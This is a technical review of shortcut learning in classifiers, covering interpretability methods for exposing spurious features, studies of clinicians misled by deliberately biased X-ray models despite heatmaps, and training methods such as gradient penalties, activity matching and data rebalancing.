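All the explanations so far came from separate methods applied to trained networks. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) compared five such methods with Attri-Net, a network that predicts from its own explanations. For each disease, Attri-Net generates a map of the features that count for or against that disease, based on how the image would have to change to look like the opposite class. A logistic regression then makes the diagnosis from the map.

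Researchers trained Attri-Net, a network built to be interpretable, and an ordinary network to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. As this share increased, both networks' AUROC on test images with the same artefact rose until it was almost perfect. Attri-Net therefore seems to have relied on the artefacts about as readily as the ordinary network.

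To score the explanations, Sun and colleagues used images for which adding the artefact reversed the diagnosis, and calculated

sensitivity = artefact pixels in the top 10% of the map / all artefact pixels.

They also checked whether the map changed when the artefact appeared. SHAP, the post hoc method Bohlen and colleagues had used on their intensive-care models, was very good at finding tags but struggled with the thin lines. Attri-Net had the best overall balance and was the only method to show the lines in a form people could interpret. The gradient-based methods did badly. Guided backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the network relied on the artefact, consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study.

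Sun and colleagues see this as evidence for Rudin's view that interpretable models are the better choice. The evidence is modest because they tested only one such network, and SHAP performed nearly as well. They dropped a planned second network because it needed lengthy tuning. No users looked at the maps, and every image in the sensitivity score contained an artefact whose position the researchers knew, so the result is about known artefacts.

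A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), comes closer to the engineer's problem. It describes a summary image of the features the network uses across a whole class. After the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of enlarged hearts, the text was clearly legible in the summary for that condition. A user could spot it without first choosing a tagged X-ray. Faint text also appeared in the summary for oedema, a build-up of fluid, although the researchers had not tagged that condition. They suggest this is because the two conditions often occur together.

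### Searches that found shortcuts nobody had planted

People have also found unknown shortcuts in ordinary networks by looking at whole classes. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, started from the fact that most classifiers end with a linear layer. In a standard network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this layer combines 2,048 internal features to score each class. They replaced it with one that minimises

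prediction error + λ × [(1 − α)/2 × Σβ² + α × Σ|β|],

where the βs are the weights. The last term sets most weights to zero, as LASSO does. With about 20 to 30 features per class, accuracy was 72.2%, down from 74.0%.

The new layer made the network much easier to follow. The researchers showed annotators five features that the network used for an unnamed class, then asked which of three photographs it would rate highest for that class. Annotators were right 63% of the time with the new layer and 36% with the old one, compared with 33% for guessing.

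Other annotators looked for shortcuts. They saw photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described in their own words what the photographs had in common, and judged whether the shared pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. They found that the network used chain-link fences to recognise baseball players and water to recognise snorkels. When Wong and colleagues edited these patterns into other photographs, the predictions changed accordingly.

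They made a less expected discovery in a language model that detects toxic comments. Its developers had trained it not to treat the names of religions, nationalities and other groups as signs of toxicity. The features in the new final layer showed that the model had overcorrected and was treating these words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of a toxic comment changed the prediction to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The same edit worked 62.2% of the time with the original final layer, so the simplified model had revealed a fault in the version people might actually use.

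Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They multiplied each internal feature by its weight for a class, then used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most among that class's training photographs. This splits the class score into a sum,

class score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …,

where each α is the contribution of one combination. For each class, software selected ten combinations for a person to inspect. The person saw the five training photographs with the highest α, heatmaps of where the combination was active, and an image that the software had generated from plain grey to make α as large as possible. If that image showed a bird feeder but no hummingbird, the network had probably learned to associate feeders with the class "hummingbird".

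The first labeller, a machine learning researcher, marked 337 spurious features in about 13 hours. A second person checked them, which left 322 in 233 classes. The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained only the spurious feature. Four networks classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, and graffiti as freight cars. ImageNet's test photographs would not reveal the hummingbird problem, because the feeders in them usually appear with hummingbirds.

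Neuhaus and colleagues also used the spurious features that people had found to correct the networks. Their method, SpuFix, sets each spurious α to zero whenever it is positive, without any retraining. They used AUROC to measure how well a network ranked real members of a class above photographs that showed only the spurious feature. For the network they had used in the search, AUROC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Part of this gain may reflect how they chose the photographs, because they had used the same αs to do so. A similar network from another team gained almost as much. Both networks had been trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images. For more accurate networks without that training, the gain was at most 0.025, though accuracy barely fell.

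### Why the searches succeeded

The labellers knew they were looking for shortcuts but not which ones existed, so their case falls between "known" and "unknown". The people who received a hint in the dog study were in a similar position. Enouen and Galhotra gave their participants a similar start by explaining shortcuts before asking them to mark bad concepts. Their example was a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them.

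The labellers were also likely to see a bird feeder, because software had picked out the photographs that activated each feature most strongly. The cause-for-concern measure, by contrast, assumes that the user sees only clean images. This is realistic for a hospital that receives a network without its training data, but too pessimistic for the developers, who can look at the training images and would find tags on only one class.

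Most of the discoveries were also familiar objects with names. A person can recognise a fence or a feeder at once, but might not notice that five X-rays are slightly blurred. A search also cannot show how much it has missed, whereas an experiment with planted artefacts can. An earlier search of ImageNet, with looser criteria, listed 630 spurious features in 357 classes but did not include the bird feeder.

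Recent methods automate more of the search. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the parts of recordings that best explain a classifier's decisions and use several audio models to describe them in words. A language model then lists the recurring concepts. In tests where the researchers controlled which correlations were present, the list reliably exposed learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. Someone still has to judge whether laughter is a legitimate clue, but they don't have to suspect it in advance. *DEXTER* (2025) similarly describes image classifiers in words, and reports that none of the five most important features for "dog sled" in one network included a sled. Its study of 100 people examined how well the explanations matched what the classifier attended to, but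 did not test whether participants would have rejected a faulty classifier.

Grouping saliency maps by similarity, which revealed the padding around aeroplane pictures, also doesn't require guessing the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had only 800 training images, and as few as eight in a class didn't fit the misleading pattern. They found that the grouping worked less well when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare, and a small hospital dataset could easily have both problems.

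## Clinicians shown explanations from a biased model

Clinicians usually see a model's explanations one at a time, while trying to diagnose a patient, whereas a developer can spend hours studying them. Regulators have still hoped that clinicians would notice when a model is using the wrong information. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested this safeguard in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023.

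### A model that predicted age

In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that matched the reference diagnosis.

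The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help, to establish a baseline. For the next six, they also saw a model's rating of how likely each condition was. The ratings came from a standard model for three of these patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps as well, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

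One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age from the X-ray and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so it relied entirely on a shortcut. Its heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these maps obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, set out a more modest hypothesis, that explanations would restore part of the accuracy lost to biased advice.

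| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with biased advice, covering three patients, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. For example, an 85-year-old with heart failure might also be wrongly treated for pneumonia.

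### What the interval rules out

With biased advice, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The data are compatible with heatmaps slightly reducing accuracy or with their recovering almost two thirds of the 11.3 points lost. The study could reliably detect only a benefit of about seven points or more. It does not show that the heatmaps were useless, although Jabbour and colleagues concluded that they did not mitigate the harm.

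The study shows that heatmaps did not adequately protect clinicians from the model's bias. Even at the most favourable end of the interval, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 4.9 points worse than they would have with no model.

The heatmaps also seem to have improved accuracy about as much with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased one. If they had helped mainly by exposing the shortcut, they should have helped much more with the biased model. Both estimates are too imprecise to settle this, but they are little evidence that clinicians used the maps to catch bad advice.

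### Why obvious maps did not help

Many participants had little reason to suspect that the model was biased. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and fewer than a third had used a clinical decision support tool. A clinician who does not know that models can rely on shortcuts may mistake a highlighted collarbone for a display quirk. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

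A shortcut such as the chest tube can go unnoticed when the map highlights plausible anatomy. That is a weaker explanation for the clinicians' results here, because the maps marked areas well away from the lungs. But a clinician who saw highlighted bone would still have to work out that the model was estimating age.

Trust in the advice probably mattered more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

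Explanations can add to this trust. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that some measures against over-reliance backfire because they imply that an AI system suits the user's task better than it does. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians who were shown explanations followed the model's predictions 86% of the time on average, which the researchers interpret as over-reliance. More experienced clinicians followed the predictions more often, the reverse of what the mammogram study would suggest, but ten people are too few to establish a trend. The cases the model got wrong also seemed harder, so some clinicians might have made the same mistakes alone.

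Clinicians also can't diagnose a patient just by recognising that an explanation is bad. Even those who dismissed the age model would have had to return to their own judgement, which its rating might already have influenced.

### Limits and replies

The study was a web survey, so participants could not re-examine the patient or order another test. They were younger than the average clinician, with a median age of 34. All of them were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and other specialists might have understood the heatmaps better. Each participant saw only three patients with biased advice. Someone who used the age model for months might notice that it kept highlighting bone, or that it diagnosed pneumonia in nearly every elderly patient. But a biased model in actual use would probably combine its shortcut with real signs of disease, which would make its heatmaps less obviously wrong.

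In a *JAMA* editorial, the Yale cardiologist Rohan Khera and colleagues called the results concerning. They warned that the time pressure many clinicians work under would probably make such errors worse, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The survey may therefore have understated the problem. Suman Pal, a hospital physician at the University of New Mexico who was not involved in the study, told The Hospitalist that researchers should investigate how to train clinicians to recognise AI's limitations.

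The philosophers Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend such methods more broadly in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations, but argue that explanations can still help people distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. The radiologists were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

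This result is compatible with Jabbour's. If a heatmap marks a supposed lesion, a radiologist can check whether one is there. Highlighted bone gives them no similar way to check for pneumonia. A heatmap may therefore help radiologists catch individual mistakes without helping them much to expose a shortcut.

### A clear model with a visible mistake

The problem extends beyond post hoc explanations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw it as a black box. The model used either two features or eight, but every participant saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how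 the researchers presented the model.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments, but one test case had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. The researchers measured how far people departed from the model as

|model's prediction − participant's own estimate|.

The model priced this apartment far too high, so a larger departure from its prediction was better. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the model's weights departed from the prediction less than those who could not. The result was the same in the second experiment, where prices were scaled down to typical American levels. People who saw a clear model with two features understood how it worked well enough to guess its predictions better, but they were no better at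 knowing when to ignore it.

The apartment with three bathrooms was invented, so it had no true price. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights and people who did not did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, but those who saw the weights made worse estimates of the actual price. On both apartments, people with any version of the model gave higher estimates than people with no model, which suggests that the prediction anchored their judgement.

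Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. The note essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights, but people who saw them still did no better than people who saw a black box. It also required someone to know which cases were unusual.

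In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. This may be because they had already noticed the strange layout, but the researchers also shortened the practice phase and shuffled the order of the apartments, which may have affected the results.

These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, in which readers found the asthma problem in a transparent model. Those readers were examining the model itself, with medical knowledge and plenty of time, while the apartment buyers and Jabbour's clinicians were making one decision after another. Inspecting a model seems to work better as a separate job than as something users do while relying on its advice.

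### Doctors who did reject unsafe advice

A more realistic experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis. They then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system, along with four kinds of explanation, including the most important inputs and similar past cases. For two of the six patients, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

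The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they would either stop the recommendation or ask for a senior opinion. But the explanations do not seem to be why they caught the unsafe advice. Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but did not look at the explanations more often.

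Every doctor had access to explanations, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without them. The doctors probably caught the bad advice because the recommended doses were extreme and they had already chosen their own doses. A model that relies on a shortcut is harder to catch, because pneumonia is a reasonable diagnosis for an 85-year-old who is struggling to breathe.

### When explanations helped

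Some studies have found that explanations help people deal with wrong advice. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, people without medical training sometimes corrected a wrong answer after seeing the explanation for an AI prediction that was also wrong. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider their own reasoning.

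Such benefits are not consistent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the wider literature, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Not all of these studies involved faulty advice, so the count is weak evidence about shortcuts in particular.

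The format of the explanations may account for some of the variation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. In several, explanations based on examples or named concepts were associated with better decisions and more favourable results on over-reliance. Heatmaps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, and their effects on decisions were less clear. This fits the dog-breed study, where only a concept test, combined with a hint, led people to reject the faulty classifier. But Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and comparisons across studies cannot isolate the effect of format.

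Interviews with radiologists about AI for cancer staging suggest why the format of an explanation could matter. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions and find local errors, but did not help them judge how the system had reached the overall stage. They most trusted the type that matched their own clinical reasoning, though it took more effort to use.

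An explanation that matches clinical reasoning can carry a risk of its own. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built a system that recommends insulin doses and explains them. They fitted each explanation by minimising

mismatch with the model's behaviour + Σ λₖ × violation of medical rule k,

where a larger λₖ enforces rule k more strictly. Doctors helped to write the rules and judged the resulting explanations more correct. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with the system's help, while senior clinicians changed little.

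However, the rules constrain only the explanation, not the underlying model. If the model had learned something like the asthma pattern, a strict enough rule could remove that pattern from the explanation even though it still affected the recommended dose. A clinician would then see sensible reasons for advice that depended on a shortcut.

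## Training X-ray models to look in the right place

If clinicians often miss a shortcut, developers can try to remove it before the model reaches the clinic. One way is to have an expert outline the relevant part of each training image, then penalise the network for relying on anything outside the outline. KnoBo's penalty on concept weights has a similar aim, but this method works on pixels, so the network doesn't need named findings.

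### Penalising pixels or matching activity

A 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues, *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the idea. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, training minimises

label error + λ × Σ (∂(log p₀ + log p₁) / ∂xᵢ)²,

where p₁ and p₀ are the predicted probabilities of disease and no disease, and the sum covers every pixel xᵢ outside the expert's mask. Each term squares the output's slope at one pixel, the same gradient that many saliency maps show. If s is the log-odds of disease, the slope inside the brackets equals

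(1 − 2p₁) × ∂s/∂xᵢ.

Suppose that brightening one pixel of a hospital marker by one unit raises the log-odds of disease by 2. The pixel adds 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 to the sum if the network gives the patient a 90% chance of disease, but nothing if it gives a 50% chance. The penalty therefore falls mostly on confident predictions. It also measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it could stay low for a network that responds to whether a marker is present but not to its exact brightness.

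Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared this penalty with several alternatives. One of them, GradMask, penalises the slope of the difference between the two class scores, which does not vanish at 50%. Their own method, activity matching, does not use slopes at all. It shows the network each X-ray twice, once complete and once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and minimises

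label error + λ × ‖o(masked image) − o(complete image)‖,

where o is the network's internal activity near its last layer. The network has to produce much the same activity whether the surroundings are intact or scrambled. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two kinds of activity apart, and trains the first to prevent it. The simplest alternative is to train on the masked images alone and test on complete ones.

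### Better transfer without better maps

Viviano and colleagues first tried the methods on artificial pictures of one or two crosses, with a box whose position indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong answer in testing. An ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUROC of about 0. Networks trained with the penalties or activity matching relied on it less, and those with better saliency maps also tended to have higher AUROCs.

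They then built two harder tests from real X-rays. In the first, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart. During training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 90% of those without it came from the American NIH collection. The test images reversed these proportions. The mask was a circle that hid the edges of the image, where the two collections differed. In the second test, networks had to recognise pneumonia, and the misleading cue was the camera view, whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the pneumonia.

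To score a saliency map, the researchers kept as many of its brightest pixels as there were in the mask, then calculated

match = pixels in both / pixels in either.

A match of 0.40 means that about 57% of the brightest pixels lay inside the mask. The figures in the table are averages over ten training runs and use maps based on plain gradients.

| Training method | Two hospitals: AUROC | Two hospitals: match | Camera view: AUROC | Camera view: match |
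|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activity matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

When neither the hospital nor the view predicted the disease, ordinary networks scored 0.93 and 0.76. The shortcuts therefore lowered scores substantially, and the best correction in the two-hospital task recovered less than a third of that drop.

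Training on masked images gave the highest average AUROC in that task, although its maps matched the mask no better than an ordinary network's. Its results also varied more between runs. Activity matching and GradMask improved both the AUROC and the maps. In the camera-view task, however, activity matching raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its maps stayed as poor as before. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. A developer who chose the network with the best maps would have ended up with an AUROC 0.19 lower than activity matching achieved.

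The ordinary network's AUROC of 0.20 means that it was usually wrong, because it followed the camera view. GradMask raised the score to 0.49, which suggests that it weakened this shortcut but that the network had not learned enough about pneumonia to overcome what remained of it. The original penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* did not help in either task.

Poor maps could explain part of the mismatch, since gradient-based maps often mark things a network does not use. But Viviano and colleagues also made maps by covering parts of the image and watching the output, and activity matching scored no better on those (0.04, against 0.08 for ordinary training). They suggest another reason, which is that a filter learned inside the mask can still respond to something similar outside it. This would make the map extend beyond the mask without necessarily harming the diagnosis.

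A shortcut can also lie inside the mask. The direction of the beam changes how the whole chest looks, so a box around the pneumonia still contains some trace of that direction.

### The cost of correcting a model that has no shortcut

Correcting for a shortcut can harm a model when the data contains no shortcut. When hospital and disease were not linked, activity matching lowered the AUROC for an enlarged heart from 0.93 to 0.63. When view and pneumonia were not linked, it lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60, and training on masked images lowered it to 0.50. GradMask, by contrast, stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training in both cases. A developer therefore needs good evidence of a shortcut before choosing a strong correction.

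The researchers also chose settings and decided when to stop training using validation images that had the same reversed link as the test images. A developer with only the original data would not have this help and would have to make those choices without seeing the shortcut fail.

Viviano and colleagues now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose this kind of failure, though they note that they used small samples and severe shifts, and that other settings might show a stronger relationship. Their results are good evidence that a better map does not prove better transfer. They do not undermine the COVID-19 study, where maps highlighted hospital markers and the researchers then confirmed the shortcut by editing the images.

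An experiment on everyday objects was more favourable to steering. Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, trained networks on photographs and regularly checked whether the brightest point of each saliency map fell on the object. If it did not, they blocked the network's internal activity outside the object's outline. They report that this improved recognition in six unfamiliar kinds of image, including paintings and sketches. The difference from the X-ray results makes sense, because an object such as a skateboard has a clear outline that separates it from its background. Because the method blocks activity directly, the result does not show that a penalty on the map would also improve recognition.

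### The right part of the eye for the wrong reason

A network trained to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, can look in the right place and still take a shortcut. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre. A cup that is large relative to the disc suggests glaucoma, but a large disc alone does not.

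In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 1,345 eye photographs with different parts removed. The results looked reassuring at first, because networks that saw only the optic disc had an AUROC of 0.78, while those that saw everything except the disc scored 0.58, or 0.44 when a box also hid the disc's shape.

The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only. The disc-only networks' AUROC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there, which suggests that they were using size as a sign of disease. This is only an imperfect test of disc size, because a larger window also shows more of the surrounding eye. It is even weaker evidence about networks trained on complete photographs, which have no window to measure. But it shows why a saliency map centred on the disc would not be enough to tell which feature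 of the disc a network was using. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relied on it could do worse for groups with few patients in the training data.

Sourget and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from PadChest with a box covering the lungs. The networks still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.74. A logistic regression on birth year, sex and camera view scored only 0.60, so the rest of the image gave the networks more information than those three variables. Some conditions leave signs outside the lungs, such as an enlarged heart, but a radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

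Networks trained only on the right region mostly did not transfer better than those trained on complete images. On complete X-rays from the NIH collection, networks trained on complete images detected fluid around the lungs with an AUROC of 0.72, while those trained on the lungs alone scored 0.53. The lungs-only network was clearly better only for a collapsed lung (0.60 against 0.56). For glaucoma, the disc-only network fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on complete photographs from another collection. Part of these losses probably came from training the networks on cut-out images but testing them on complete ones. A precise outline can also remove useful evidence, and keeping a box around the lungs instead raised the score for fluid to 0.67.

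### Rebalancing the training data

Developers who know the shortcut can change how much each training image counts instead of adjusting the model's explanations. This requires group labels, which record the diagnosis and the misleading cue for each image. If most patients with a disease are men and most without it are women, the rare groups are women with the disease and men without it. Repeating images from those groups during training weakens the link between sex and diagnosis.

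Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested this on chest X-rays in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis of fluid around the lungs in 95% of training images. They also tested it on eye scans, where the diagnosis was drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the cue was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. The test images again reversed the link between cue and diagnosis.

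They compared rebalancing with methods that separate the two kinds of information inside the network. One of these splits the network's summary of an image into a part z₁ for the disease and a part z₂ for the cue, then minimises

average label error + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D is the distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are statistically independent.

| Training method | Chest X-rays: AUROC | Eye scans: AUROC |
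|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Separation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.98 |

On chest X-rays, almost all of the improvement came from rebalancing. It also raised the AUROC on the collection's original test images from 0.79 to 0.88 and made training finish sooner. Separation added more on the eye scans.

Rebalancing weakened the cue but did not remove it. A simple classifier could recover a patient's sex from the disease part of the summary 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after both methods. A network trained with rebalancing alone still scored nearly as well on the reversed X-rays as one trained with both, so a network can evidently keep some information about a patient's sex without relying on it much for the diagnosis.

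Müller and Berens did not test any explanation-based method, so we cannot tell from their study which approach is better, but their results set a high standard for the alternatives. In the two-hospital experiment, about 550 of the 5,542 training images broke the misleading pattern, so a developer could have rebalanced the data. Viviano and colleagues did not include rebalancing as a comparison.

### When there are only eight exceptions

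Rebalancing becomes harder when very few images break the pattern, because the network can memorise them. Delzer and Bender compared correction methods on the same small datasets they had used to test the grouping of saliency maps, most of which had only eight training images in each rare group. The tasks included recognising smiles, finding breast cancer in tissue from two hospitals that produced differently coloured images, and judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, where size was the misleading cue.

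Two of the methods relied on group labels without using explanations. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the largest error, aiming to minimise

the maximum over groups g of the average error in g.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of examples from every group. It assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight.

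The other three methods came from research on explanations. P-ClArC finds the cue's direction in the network's internal activity, much as TCAV does for a concept, then removes that component. RR-ClArC instead penalises the network's sensitivity to the cue, in roughly the sense that TCAV measures it:

label error + λ × (sensitivity to the cue)².

This applies the idea of *Right for the Right Reasons* to a concept instead of a region, so in principle it can handle a cue that is spread over the whole image.

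The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates altered images that change the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. For example, if a face is still not smiling but the network now classifies it as smiling, CFKD adds the image to the training set with the label "not smiling".

Delzer and Bender measured accuracy in each group and took the average with each group weighted equally. The table shows the mean of these averages over all nine versions of the tasks and, separately, over the three medical ones.

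| Method | All nine | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 75.9% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 77.6% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 78.7% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 79.3% |

The explanation-based methods did better overall, and CFKD came first in six of the nine versions. On medical images, however, it led Group DRO by less than two points. In one version of the cancer task, CFKD did not improve on the uncorrected network, and DFR did best.

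In some ways, the comparison also favoured CFKD, which Bender helped to invent. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the misleading pattern, so CFKD used information that the other methods lacked. DFR works best with separate images for its final step, but here it had to reuse training images, usually just 32 of them.

CFKD is also partly a form of rebalancing. The images it adds are mostly new examples for the rare groups, so the explanations fill gaps in the data. This may be its main advantage over reweighting, because CFKD can work even when the training set contains no exceptions to the spurious correlation.

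P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need group labels too. Delzer and Bender tried to create them by grouping saliency maps, but got no usable labels for four of the nine versions. In the smile task, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there. With automatic labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because the validation sets usually had only two images in each rare group.

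### Keeping two maps apart

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, combined group labels with saliency maps. They train one network to predict the label and another to predict the misleading cue, such as the background. Training then minimises

label error + λ₁ × cue error + λ₂ × similarity of the two networks' maps.

If both maps highlight the same water behind a bird, the label network has to use other parts of the image. Nobody needs to draw a mask, but someone must record the background of every training image.

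The table shows accuracy in the group where the model is least accurate, such as waterbirds on land. The strict version of eX2L compares the maps pixel by pixel, while the looser one compares their overall pattern.

| Test | Ordinary | Group DRO | eX2L, strict | eX2L, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 23.7% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Hair colour and gender | 39.6% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
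| Dog breeds, easy | 84.1% | 90.3% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Dog breeds, hard | 54.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% | 64.3% |

eX2L beats Group DRO by a large margin only on the hard dog test, where the strict version's result had a standard deviation of almost nine points over three runs. With a larger network, its lead on that test shrank from 12 points to under 3. eX2L also takes about twice as long to train.

Much of the improvement seems to come from sampling every group equally during training, which eX2L and Group DRO did and the ordinary network did not. When Medina and colleagues tried eX2L without equal sampling on the bird task, its worst-group accuracy on validation images fell from 85.7% to 53.4% for the strict version and to 18.1% for the looser one. They did not report results for an ordinary network with equal sampling, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed on their own.

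In the hair-colour experiment, the strict version may have penalised useful evidence, because hair is evidence of both hair colour and gender, so the two maps should overlap. The same problem could arise with X-rays, since a patient's sex or position changes how the chest itself looks. Forcing the maps apart could push a network away from the lungs. It would also not help with glaucoma, where the right feature and the shortcut are both in the optic disc.

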